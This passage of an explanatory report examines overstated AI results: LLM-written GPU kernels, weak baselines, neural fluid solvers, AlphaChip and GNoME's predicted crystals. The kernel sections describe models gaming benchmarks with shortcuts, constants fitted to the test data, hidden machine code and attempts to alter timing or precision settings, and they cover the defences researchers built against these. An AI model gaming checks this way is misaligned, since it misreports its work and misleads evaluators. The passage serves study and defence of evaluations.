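The easiest defence is to calculate the minimum time the task could take. In the ReLU task, a kernel must read and write 1.6 billion numbers of 4 bytes each, or 12.9 gigabytes in total. The H200 processor that Zhang and colleagues used can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so the task takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. If PyTorch needs about 7 milliseconds, as it did on the older H100, no kernel that does all the work can be more than about 2.6 times faster. A reported speedup of 374x is therefore impossible. However, the calculation can't expose a fake speedup of 2x, because that is within the limit.

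Zhang and colleagues also added hidden tests. They ran each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and a kernel had to pass all four. On 29 of the 250 tasks (11.6%), at least one model wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. On six more (2.4%), both the hidden tests and a switch to a faster PyTorch baseline changed the result. The negated inputs caught the most failures, including the ReLU shortcut. With the original baseline, the hidden tests cut GPT-5.5's mean speedup on single operations from 1.37x to 1.17x.

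Not all of these failures are exploits. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated variance with a formula that works for small inputs but loses accuracy on larger ones, and its error reached 0.236 when the inputs tripled. The hidden tests will miss any error that stays small in all four versions. They also keep the input size fixed, because writing a kernel for one size is a normal way to make it fast.

Isolation deals with a different set of tricks. Lin and colleagues run each submission in its own process, give it fresh copies of the inputs at new addresses, and check that the timing functions are still the originals. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a harness that also restores the global precision settings before it times the reference, because candidates had tried to change them. These measures don't stop the ReLU shortcut, which doesn't tamper with the harness. Isolation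 can also exclude legitimate programs, since some use extra streams and Lin and colleagues ban them all.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) goes further and runs each kernel inside the software that serves a real language model, so stale or missing results soon spoil the model's answers. Testing kernels together seems worthwhile even when nobody cheats. In *FastKernels* (2026), 71 generated modules were correct and faster than the production versions when tested alone, but 26 of them (37%) failed when their components were also generated kernels.

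Static analysis examines a program without running it. Makora's version starts at the program's entry point, follows every name it finds, and rejects the program if none leads to a custom kernel. This catches a kernel that is never called, but misses one that only multiplies by one or sits in a branch that never runs, because the check can still reach the kernel's name. Tehrani and colleagues therefore have GPT-5 read the code as well. Lin and colleagues found submissions that hid compiled machine code in a text string, where reading the source doesn't reveal what it does.

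To estimate how many exploits the hidden tests miss, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 review each one separately of the 453 kernels that had passed those tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers then read these six and confirmed four as exploits (0.9% of the 453). The other two were written for a fixed size, which is allowed.

The four are a mixed group:

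- Kimi K2.6 matched labels to rows instead of columns in a loss function and got 8.3x. The task averages more than a billion values, so the mix-up hardly changes the result. This could well be an ordinary mistake.
- GPT-5.5 got 4.3x on a running product of 32,768 numbers by stopping once the product had rounded to zero. Zero times any finite number is zero, so the answer is wrong only if a later input is infinite or not a number. The speedup, however, depends on the test's small inputs.
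- Gemini 3 Flash replaced a calculated scaling factor with a constant that is correct for the test data, for a gain of 1.1x.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 started a recurrent network from zeros instead of random numbers and gained 2%.

There may be more exploits than the four confirmed. Claude alone flagged eight more kernels, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications that stayed within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly over rare edge cases. The team removed the four confirmed exploits by asking for new kernels without showing the model the test inputs. They did this only for the affected tasks because someone has to write a new description of the inputs by hand each time.

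Zhong and colleagues automated the repair of the harness. One language model attacks it, another patches each hole the first one finds, and an honest solution has to keep passing. On the task they used for evaluation, the attack success rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both fell to 0%. At first the patched harness also rejected every honest kernel. The patches had blocked PyTorch's usual way of loading custom kernels, and nobody noticed because the honest solution used as a check loaded its code differently. After the team relaxed two rules, 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's passed. An attack counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12x, so smaller fake speedups may have gone uncounted.

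The newest work mostly evaluates the tests themselves. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) plants faults in working kernels to see whether benchmarks detect them. *KernelAudit* (2026) argues that comparing outputs can't show whether a kernel did the work in the permitted way. *LARK* (2026) replaces testing on sample inputs with proofs in Lean, though a proof helps only if it proves the right statement.

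Stricter tests find many more failures, but the number depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) re-examined kernels that had already passed other checks, and 68.6% failed in one run. It also audited 213 kernels from Sakana's archive that Sakana's harness had marked as correct. All 213 failed at first, mainly because they were designed for 32-bit numbers only. Ignoring precision, 43 (20.2%) still failed. The faults in 37 of those included working only for a particular input shape, which Zhang and colleagues would allow. Only one failed the check on output values. This is fairly reassuring about ordinary kernels in the archive, but the audit took the first eligible single-operation kernels on the list and did not seek out those with record speedups.

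## Speedups measured against weak baselines

A kernel's speedup is misleading if the baseline is slow, even when the kernel does all the required computation, passes every test and is timed accurately. In KernelBench, much of the apparent speedup came from a PyTorch setting that the benchmark left disabled.

### The TF32 setting

A standard 32-bit number uses one bit for its sign, 8 for its order of magnitude and 23 for its digits. TF32, an Nvidia format, keeps the first two parts but only 10 bits of digits, so it has 19 bits in all. TF32 numbers are therefore no more precise than the 16-bit ones that some kernels use to gain speed. This lower precision lets the processor multiply matrices on its Tensor Cores, circuits that handle small blocks of a matrix at once. Zhang and colleagues put the speedup at up to 8x for large matrix multiplications, with a negligible loss of accuracy for neural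 networks.

PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices at full precision unless the user turns on TF32, a faster, lower-precision mode, and KernelBench left it off. A kernel that only called Nvidia's own matrix library with TF32 on could look several times faster than PyTorch, although any PyTorch user can get the same gain with one line of code. Zhang estimates that turning on TF32 makes PyTorch more than 1.5 times faster on 24% of the tasks.

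In July 2026, the team published results for seven models, using this stronger baseline and the hidden tests described earlier. Each model wrote five kernels per task, and the fastest correct one counted. GPT-5.5's mean speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, which means its kernels went from taking 30% less time than PyTorch to taking 14% more. The other six models scored between 0.47x and 0.80x, and none of the seven reached 1x on any of the benchmark's three levels.

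These are geometric means, which suit ratios better than ordinary averages do. If one kernel takes 1 millisecond where PyTorch takes 4, and another takes 4 where PyTorch takes 1, the speedups are 4x and 0.25x. Their ordinary average is 2.125x, even though the kernels and PyTorch each take 5 milliseconds in total. Their geometric mean is the square root of 4 × 0.25, which is 1x.

A faster baseline on a minority of tasks can substantially lower the geometric mean speedup. If PyTorch became four times faster on a quarter of the tasks, the mean speedup would fall by a factor of 4^(1/4), or about 1.41, from 1.43x to 1.01x without a change to any kernel.

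The TF32 baseline lowered speedups more than the hidden tests did, especially on the second level, where matrix multiplications and convolutions often take up most of the running time. There, the baseline cut GPT-5.5's mean speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85x. On the first level, which consists of single operations, the hidden tests cut the mean to 1.17x, and the TF32 baseline then cut it to 0.90x. On a log scale, the baseline accounts for about 95% of the fall on the second level and 62% on the first.

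Zhang and colleagues counted a task as affected by the baseline if at least one model's speedup fell by half or more when TF32 was on. The baseline correction alone affected 53 of the 250 tasks (21.2%), nearly twice as many as the hidden tests alone. Another 162 tasks were unaffected by either correction.

Some gains survived, including an 8.5x speedup over ordinary PyTorch from a kernel GPT-5.5 wrote for GELU, a function that networks apply to each number separately. PyTorch ran GELU as seven kernels, each of which read from and wrote to memory, and GPT-5.5 merged them into one. TF32 makes no difference here because GELU involves no matrix multiplication. However, torch.compile merges such steps automatically, so the speedup over compiled code would probably be much smaller.

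### Is 0.88x too harsh?

As a check, the team repeated the test in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5 reached 1.63x on the second level and 1.12x on whole networks, but stayed at 0.90x on single operations. Its kernels were correct on 84.5% of the second-level tasks, down from 99%, and the 1.63x mean excludes the failures. Still, this is good evidence that the model can beat a baseline that already uses the Tensor Cores.

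One of these tasks casts some doubt on the 0.88x figure. It consists of a matrix multiplication followed by four small steps, which GPT-5.5 merged into one. The speedup was 1.70x in BF16 but only 0.21x against the TF32 baseline. Zhang and colleagues explain that the multiplication takes about 0.8 milliseconds and the small steps only 0.15, so merging them saves little. That explains why the gain would be small, but not why the kernel is almost five times slower than PyTorch.

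A plausible explanation is that PyTorch's multiplication used TF32 and the candidate's did not. The team describes its correction as a substitute baseline time, and concedes that it penalises models that leave the multiplication to Nvidia's library. If many kernels lost time in this way, the 0.88x figure partly reflects whether TF32 was turned on. A fair comparison needs the same precision on both sides. The models were given the standard prompt, which asks for a faster version of a 32-bit program, and Nvidia's own benchmark generally treats lower precision as an exploit.

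Using ordinary PyTorch rather than torch.compile as the baseline favours the models, so the errors don't all bias the result in the same direction. The study also covers only single-turn prompting, in which a model receives no compiler errors or running times and cannot revise its kernel. Zhang and colleagues expect that such feedback would improve the results. They tested the models in May 2026 on one type of processor, and only for running networks, not training them. The 0.88x therefore measures those models' first attempts and is a poor guide to what a long search with a newer model would achieve.

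### Measuring against the hardware

Software baselines change with releases and settings, but a given processor's limits are fixed. The speed of moving data through memory limited the ReLU task, while the speed of arithmetic usually limits large matrix products.

The Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum time needed to multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. Each of the product's 4096² entries needs about 4096 multiplications and as many additions, for a total of 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations. The processor can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 megabytes, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The processor can calculate and move data at the same time, so the minimum is the time the arithmetic takes.

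Any reading below 0.138 milliseconds therefore comes from an error in either the timing or the kernel's work. The lab would also investigate a kernel that came very close to the limit, because the calculation assumes perfect use of the Tensor Cores and no start-up time.

Lin and colleagues built a tool, SOLAR, that calculates such limits automatically from a PyTorch program. Their benchmark converts them into a SOL score (for "speed of light"):

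S = 1 / (1 + (T_k − T_SOL) / (T_b − T_SOL))

Here T_k is the candidate kernel's running time, T_b is the baseline's, and T_SOL is the hardware limit. A candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1.0, and very slow ones approach 0. An incorrect candidate scores 0 regardless of its speed.

Two kernels with the same speedup can get quite different scores. Suppose both cut the running time from 20 to 10 milliseconds, a speedup of 2x. If the hardware limit is 9 milliseconds, the score is 0.92 and there is almost no room for improvement. If the limit is 1 millisecond, the score is 0.68 and a better kernel could be ten times faster. Across the benchmark's workloads, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10 on a logarithmic scale) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit.

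A weak baseline can still inflate the score, because T_b is in the formula. If the baseline in the second example took 100 milliseconds instead of 20, the same 10-millisecond kernel would score 0.92 instead of 0.68. The ratio of running time to hardware limit would still be 10. To keep T_b strong, Lin and colleagues had AI agents optimise the PyTorch programs, and plan to use the fastest valid results as baselines for future scores. The agents' median score against the original programs was 0.732, equivalent to closing about 63% of the gap to the hardware limit. The new baselines are not public and may change between releases, so a score can only be interpreted if its release is known.

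The limit can be wrong for a particular input. SOLAR calculates it from the sizes of matrices and ignores their contents, so it would overestimate the work needed for a matrix that is mostly zeros, and a legitimate shortcut could beat the limit. Lin and colleagues treat any result that beats the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculation.

### Machine-learning solvers for fluids

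Weak baselines are also common in research on fluid flow. Physicists describe air, water and plasma with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes in space to how it changes in time. A standard solver divides space into a grid and advances the solution in small time steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Since about 2016, many researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster.

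McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every paper that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the method's speed, or a proxy such as grid size, with that of a standard solver. They went through the publications of 258 researchers and followed citations of two well-known papers, ending the search on 1 April 2023. They found 358 candidates, of which 82 met the criteria. Seventy-six of these claimed to beat the standard solver, four reported doing worse, and two had mixed or similar results.

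A comparison had to follow two rules to count as fair. The first was to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Many papers timed the network against the very accurate solver that had produced its training data, but a solver can also run faster at lower accuracy. Going from a 256 × 256 grid to a 64 × 64 one leaves a sixteenth of the cells and usually allows time steps four times longer, so the same solver does about 64 times less work. A comparison that ignored accuracy would count this as a 64-fold speedup, even though the method had not changed.

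The second rule was to use an efficient method for the equation being solved. Standard methods can differ in speed by orders of magnitude, and even specialists struggle to predict which will be fastest on a given problem.

Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 used a strong baseline, and 2 were doubtful. Of the 60, 25 compared against an inefficient method. The other 35 broke only the rule on equal accuracy, which is easier to fix. The papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains.

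McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven of them, the standard solver now beat the network. Some of the changes were very large:

| Network and problem | Original claim | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | Up to 1,000x faster | 7x faster |
| DeepONet, one-dimensional advection | 24x faster | 10x slower |
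| Physics-informed DeepONet, one-dimensional Burgers' equation | Up to 1,000x faster | 10x slower |
| Learned correction to a coarse solver, two-dimensional turbulence | 40x to 80x faster | Slightly slower |
| Learned grid formulas, one-dimensional Burgers' equation | Grid 4 to 8 times coarser | 2 to 4 times fewer unknowns |

The Fourier neural operator is among the most cited neural networks for solving partial differential equations. It took 0.005 seconds, while the solver it was compared with took 2.2 seconds on a 256 × 256 grid, a speedup of 440x. McGreivy and Hakim reached comparable accuracy on a 7 × 7 grid with a method that fits a small polynomial in each cell, which reduced the speedup to 7x. That comparison is still uneven, because the network ran on a graphics processor and their solver ran on a laptop's ordinary processor.

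The turbulence paper followed the first rule but used a slow type of solver. The same team later helped correct its claim by repeating the test with a spectral method, which represents the flow as a sum of waves. The spectral method was faster than a similar network.

McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, where standard methods work especially well, so the ten cases they repeated are not a random sample. The pair's ratings also involved judgement. They wrote to every paper's authors and received 15 replies covering 23 papers. Seven respondents agreed and six disagreed. In response, McGreivy and Hakim changed six ratings and one repeated result. Their review leaves out weather and climate models, so it is not evidence about AI weather forecasts.

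They also found signs that researchers leave out negative results. In a separate sample of 232 abstracts that reported results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. Specialists know that physics-informed neural networks are slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem, but only 5 of 60 papers on these networks mentioned relative speed in the abstract. By comparison, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed a gain mentioned it there.

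### What has followed

Nobody appears to have overturned the review's main finding. Brandstetter (2024), in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, accepts that fair comparison has been difficult, still considers the approach promising, and calls for stronger benchmark problems. Brandstetter was the lead author of one of the ten papers McGreivy and Hakim re-examined, and so has a stake. Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, name weak baselines and reporting bias among the reasons for building a shared benchmark.

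New comparisons can instead be biased toward standard solvers. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (Chatain, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard type of solver that learns an equation's unknown coefficients from data. Its errors were 10 to 100 times smaller than those of the Fourier neural operator and two other networks. But the solver had the general form of the test equations built in, while the networks had to learn everything from examples. Some of the test data also came from the same kind of solver on a finer grid. The result supports using such a solver as a baseline when the equation's form is known, but is less informative when it isn't.

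In October 2026, Biferale and Buzzicotti still judged in *Generative AI in Turbulence* that the literature probably overstates machine learning's success. Among other remedies, they suggest that journals review a study's design before its results are known, as McGreivy and Hakim had proposed two years earlier. They also want speed comparisons to include the computation needed to produce training data and train the network.

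McGreivy and Hakim give a formula for the number of solutions N at which a network has paid for itself:

N = (C_data + C_train) / (t_B × (1 − 1/s))

C_data and C_train are the times taken to produce the data and train the network, t_B is the standard solver's time for one solution at the same accuracy, and s is the network's speedup. Suppose the solver takes one minute per solution, the data took 1,000 minutes to produce and training took 800. A network with a 10x speedup breaks even after 2,000 solutions, and one with a 1,000x speedup after about 1,802. Beyond a modest speedup, the break-even point depends far more on preparation time than on the speedup. An engineer who needs only 500 solutions would finish sooner with the standard solver in both cases.

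### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

The best-known dispute over a baseline in this field is about chip design, and it is still unresolved. A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memories, and many more small logic cells. Engineers have to place the macros so that the wires are short and the chip is fast, compact and power-efficient. In June 2021, a Google team reported in *Nature* that an AI system could do this in under six hours and match or outperform human experts on all key measures.

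The system, later named AlphaChip, divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time. A conventional program then spreads out the small cells, and a formula scores the layout on wire length, density and congestion. Reinforcement learning adjusts AlphaChip's network to make high-scoring choices more likely. *Nature*'s readers could not easily judge the baselines. According to the preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), these were a production team's manual layouts, an academic program called RePlAce, and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early on, it also accepts some that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck.

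Critics mainly object that the annealing baseline was too weak. A second group at Google wrote in 2022 that well-implemented annealing did better than AlphaChip. Outside Google, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on public chip designs in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised). Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined the two studies in a critical review.

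Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied for Google. They wrote that Cheng's first study had not run their method as published:

- It skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other chip blocks. On one public design, an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in 6.
- It used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16.
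- It stopped training too early on at least four designs.
- Its designs used older manufacturing technologies of 45 and 12 nanometres, while Google's were below 7.

Goldie and colleagues also questioned Markov's independence because he had co-written the internal Google study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They created AlphaChip, so they have an interest in the dispute too. They report that a Google committee rejected the internal study because its experiments did not support its claims, and that AlphaChip, when run properly, had beaten the study's simulated annealing. *Nature* opened an investigation in 2023 and published an addendum a year later, but did not retract the AlphaChip paper.

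Cheng and colleagues addressed most of these points in their revised study of November 2025. They started from the pre-trained network Google released in August 2024, used 256 processes to gather experience, and doubled the suggested number of training rounds. They added 7-nanometre designs, including one from Google, and evaluated the finished layouts with commercial software. They also improved their annealing program, which now scores up to 26% better than the earlier version in the same time with a quarter of the computing resources. Annealing and human experts still did better than AlphaChip, and annealing used far less computing.

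The two sides also disagree about how much pre-training matters. Cheng and colleagues point out that Google wrote in its code repository in January 2022 that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper. They add that the *Nature* paper showed a benefit from pre-training only in running time and in the formula's score, not in the chip's final power, speed and area. They tried pre-training themselves and did not confirm Google's claims about it. But Google had pre-trained on 20 of its own chip blocks for the published results, and outsiders don't have those blocks.

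Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the system. Goldie and colleagues list 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of Google's AI processors, and seven more in a general-purpose processor. They also describe a blind internal test from May 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. Licence terms prevent them from publishing the comparison. Google's use of the layouts is strong evidence that they are good, since a bad one would be expensive. It is weaker evidence about how AlphaChip compares with the baseline, because a company can use a good layout without knowing whether well-tuned annealing would have produced a better one.

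Published results on public chip designs favour the critics, while results on Google's own designs favour AlphaChip but can't be checked by anyone outside the company. As of November 2025, Google had not released all of the original data and code, and two parts of the system were available only as compiled programs that outsiders had to reconstruct. Research on the approach continues, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists AlphaChip's inefficient learning among the problems still to solve. The *Nature* paper has an addendum but has not been retracted, and its comparison with annealing is still disputed.

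## Predicted crystals and the question of whether they are new

Critics asked whether many of the crystals that Google DeepMind announced in November 2023 differed from known compounds at all, whereas the disputes over kernels, fluid solvers and chip layouts were about how much a new result improved on an old one. The question about the crystals was hard to settle because almost all of them existed only as calculations.

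### How GNoME proposed and scored crystals

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of generating candidate crystals. In the first, GNoME replaced some elements in known crystals with others, at all or only some of the sites an element occupied. This produced more than a billion candidates. A neural network then estimated the energy of each from its elements and the distances between neighbouring atoms. In the second, a network scored candidates from their chemical formulas alone, and the system tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula.

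The best candidates went on to density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a crystal's energy from approximate quantum mechanics. Over six rounds of search and retraining, the share of checked candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80% with the first method, and from less than 3% to 33% with the second. The network's average error fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom. (A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, or eV, the usual unit for energies at this scale.)

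### The convex hull

A compound is stable only if no combination of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. For example, two elements, A and B, might have only one known compound, AB, with a formation energy (energy per atom relative to the pure elements) of −0.40 eV.

To be stable, a candidate A₃B must have a lower energy than a mixture of pure A and AB with the same composition. Half of the atoms in that mixture belong to AB, so its energy is −0.20 eV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −0.15 eV per atom, it is unstable even though its formation energy is negative, because it can lower its energy by separating into A and AB. At −0.25 eV per atom, it is stable. On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest-energy mixtures form a chain of straight lines called the convex hull, and an A₃B at −0.25 eV lies 50 meV per atom below the hull drawn without it.

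New compounds also compete with each other. Suppose the search finds A₂B as well, at −0.29 eV:

| Compound | Formation energy (eV per atom) | Old hull | New hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₃B | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| A₂B | −0.29 | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| AB | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

A₂B is about 20 meV below the old hull. But once A₃B is on the hull, a mixture of A₃B and AB reaches −0.30 eV at the same composition, which leaves A₂B 10 meV above the new hull.

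### What GNoME's numbers counted

Both A₃B and A₂B would count towards GNoME's 2.2 million crystals, which were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Only A₃B would count towards the 381,000 that remained on the hull after GNoME's crystals were also compared with each other. The 421,000 stable crystals in the announcement included these 381,000 and about 40,000 older entries that were still on the hull.

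Merchant and Cubuk described the 2.2 million as "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". They don't show the calculation, but they write that computational methods had found 28,000 materials in the previous decade. At 2,800 a year, 2.2 million would take 786 years. But the 28,000 were on the hull of their time, so it is fairer to compare them with the 381,000, which would take about 136 years.

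The hull depends on the accuracy of the calculated energies. When Merchant and colleagues recalculated GNoME's two- and three-element crystals with a more accurate version of DFT, 84% stayed stable, compared with about 90% for the Materials Project, a large public database of calculated crystals. So GNoME's energies look only slightly less reliable than the ones chemists were already using.

The third number, 736, is the only one that counts crystals made in a laboratory. GNoME started from database copies made in 2021. While the project ran, other laboratories kept making compounds and adding them to the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimentally measured structures. Of these compounds, 736 matched structures that GNoME had found independently.

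This is good evidence that the method can find compounds that exist. It doesn't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make the other 380,000, and the chemists who made the 736 were not testing GNoME's list. It would also be odd to credit GNoME with discovering compounds that others had already made by the time of the announcement.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery*, list 17 such matches. Ten of them belong to four families whose members differ by a single element, including four ruthenium oxides with holmium, dysprosium, thulium or lutetium. Chemists also find new compounds by swapping one element for a similar one, so a GNoME entry found this way can still be valuable.

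### Why the calculations always give ordered crystals

A DFT calculation can't directly represent compositional disorder, in which similar elements share sites at random. It requires a specific element at each position in the unit cell, and because the cell repeats, any arrangement in a small cell produces a regular pattern. Researchers can approximate a random mixture with large cells and many arrangements, but this takes too much computing for hundreds of thousands of candidates.

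Temperature is also part of the problem. A crystal at temperature T tends towards the state with the lowest free energy, E − TS, where E is energy and S is entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are possible. At absolute zero the TS term is zero, so the arrangement with the lowest energy is the stable one, even if the difference in energy is tiny.

At furnace temperatures, a crystal stays ordered only if its energy is much lower than that of the disordered version. If two elements share a site equally, random mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C that is about 76 meV. One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO₂, has terbium and samarium on separate sites. These make up two of every five atoms, so mixing them would lower the free energy by about 30 meV per atom. To stay ordered, the crystal would need an energy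 at least that much lower than the average random arrangement. This seems unlikely, since the two ions have the same charge and their radii differ by only about 4%.

One of Cheetham and Seshadri's examples is TbSmSeO₂. If its terbium and samarium atoms are not ordered, it has the same structure as La₂SeO₂, which chemists have known for decades.

The number of such entries can grow quickly. Yttrium and the 14 rare earths that Cheetham and Seshadri group with it have very similar chemistry. If a structure's cell has four sites for these 15 elements, there are 3,045 ways to fill them with at least two different elements, ignoring the order. Each has its own chemical formula, so a database could list 3,045 new compounds where a chemist would see one family of mixed crystals. Not all of them would reach the hull.

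To check for novelty in its main results, GNoME's substitution step skipped any composition already in the Materials Project or the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD). But both databases started from the ordered crystals in the ICSD, so a composition known only as a disordered crystal was probably missing from both, and GNoME could count it as new. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) suggest that the check may even have pushed GNoME towards compositions prone to disorder, because it removed so many of the ordered ones.

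Swapping only some of an element's atoms probably added to the problem. Merchant and colleagues trace 232,477 of the 381,000 stable crystals (61%) to such partial swaps. This technique can produce real ordered compounds, such as double perovskites, in which two different metals alternate. But when the two metals are nearly identical, it produces an ordered version of what is probably a random mixture.

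### What Cheetham and Seshadri found

Cheetham and Seshadri asked whether the predicted compounds were credible (a laboratory could make them), novel (more than trivial extensions of known compounds) and useful (showing some evidence of a function). They looked for problems among the first 250 of 2,047 entries in an online selection of GNoME's crystals, then drew ten at random from the full list of 384,870.

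TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ has an old structure that takes work to recognise. GNoME's cell has sides of 6.14, 9.23 and 6.89 ångströms and one angle of 90.1°. Terbium, holmium and thulium are all rare earths of similar size, so writing R for any of them reduces the formula to R₁₂Co₄, or R₃Co. Compounds of this type are known for most rare earths. One of them, Ho₃Co, has sides of 6.92, 9.29 and 6.21 ångströms and only right angles. The two cells are almost the same, with the first and third sides swapped, but a search by formula or symmetry would miss the match.

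Other entries failed on credibility. TbSmF₃₀ contains so much fluorine that some of it sits in the crystal as separate F₂ molecules, which no known fluoride does. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, pointed out another odd prediction, H₂O₁₁, in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*

The list also contains 18,138 compounds (4.7%) of promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in tiny amounts. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. These compounds may well be stable, but few people could make them, and most have no obvious use.

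Cheetham and Seshadri's strongest evidence is about symmetry, because it covers the whole list. Many crystals are centrosymmetric, meaning every atom has an identical partner on the opposite side of a central point. Putting different elements in those two positions breaks the symmetry, so artificial ordering should produce too many crystals without it. Cheetham and Seshadri found that the four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list all lack such a centre and account for about 35% of the entries. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks one, and it accounts for 1%. The two most common types in the ICSD cover about 16% of known structures but only a little over 2% of GNoME's.

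Some real crystals also lose symmetry when they cool, which could explain part of the gap. Cheetham and Seshadri considered this but saw no sign of it in the entries they examined.

All ten of the randomly chosen compounds had a known structural relative in the ICSD, and only one had the same symmetry as its relative. But ten is a very small sample. If 74% of all entries had a known relative, all ten entries in a random sample would still have one about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with about 100,000 entries having no known relative.

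Cheetham and Seshadri count a new composition in a known structure as a new compound, and they were impressed that GNoME had found one (Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈) in a complicated family of alloys. The more serious objection is to entries that would lose their distinct structure once similar elements mixed. They also argue that none of the 384,870 entries is yet a "material", because nobody has demonstrated a use for one, but that argument is largely about what the word means.

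### DeepMind's reply

DeepMind told 404 Media in April 2024 that it stood by all the claims in its paper. It said that many entries deliberately combined known structures with different elements, and that other scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted compounds. The first point is reasonable, since new compositions in old structures can have valuable properties, but it doesn't address the objection about disorder.

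Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the project's leaders, later conceded in a *Nature* news feature that many of the ordered structures would probably turn out to be disordered. Cubuk, who by October 2025 had left DeepMind to found a company, described GNoME as a guide to compounds worth investigating. A DeepMind spokesperson said GNoME's predictions had helped chemists make several previously unknown caesium compounds. Those compounds are better evidence of GNoME's usefulness than the 736 matches, because the predictions came before the experiments and influenced them.

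### An estimate of how many are disordered

Jakob and colleagues tried to measure the problem across the whole list. They started with 219,719 structures from the ICSD, 47% of which had some kind of disorder. To get consistent data, they kept only structures measured at normal temperature and pressure and excluded those in which a single element fills a site only part of the time. Of the remaining 118,684 structures, 35% had two or more elements sharing a site.

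They trained a neural network to predict this kind of disorder from the chemical formula alone. It was right 90% of the time on structures held back for testing, compared with 65% for always guessing "ordered".

The network estimates the probability that each formula is disordered. With a threshold of 50%, it classified 84% of GNoME's compounds as disordered. With a stricter threshold of 70%, it classified 80% as disordered, and it wrongly flagged just under 5% of the ordered compounds in the test data. It classified 39% to 47% of the Materials Project's compounds as disordered, excluding those also in the ICSD.

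*Nature* applied the 80% to 84% figure to the roughly 380,000 compounds that DeepMind had highlighted, but Jakob and colleagues used a later, larger release, with 554,054 structures on the hull or within 1 meV per atom of it. The percentage for the original list may be similar, but they did not report it separately.

A false-alarm rate of 5% can't explain an estimate of 80%. But the rate may not hold for GNoME's compounds, which differ considerably from the training data. They tend to contain more elements, for example. Jakob and colleagues acknowledge this and call the estimate significantly uncertain. The network also flagged nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten random compounds, which is somewhat reassuring. The exception contains actinium, which is rare in the training data. But nobody had made these compounds, so this shows only that the network's results match the judgment of two experts.

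If the estimate is roughly right, most of GNoME's entries will not form as predicted. It is less clear how much that matters to someone looking for a useful material. The University of Bayreuth's *New Study Reveals Limitations of AI-Based Material Prediction* (2025) warns that the real properties could differ markedly from those predicted. In the paper itself, Jakob and colleagues are milder, writing that an ordered model can still help estimate a disordered crystal's properties.

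Even if the higher figure is right and 84% of GNoME's 381,000 crystals are disordered, about 61,000 are not, which is more than the 48,000 stable crystals known before. Xin and colleagues used a different model, which predicts whether a laboratory could make a structure, and a similar share of candidates passed (92,310 of 554,054, or 17%). Their filter is probably too strict, since it rejected six of the 17 compounds that chemists had already made.

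### Trying to make predicted compounds

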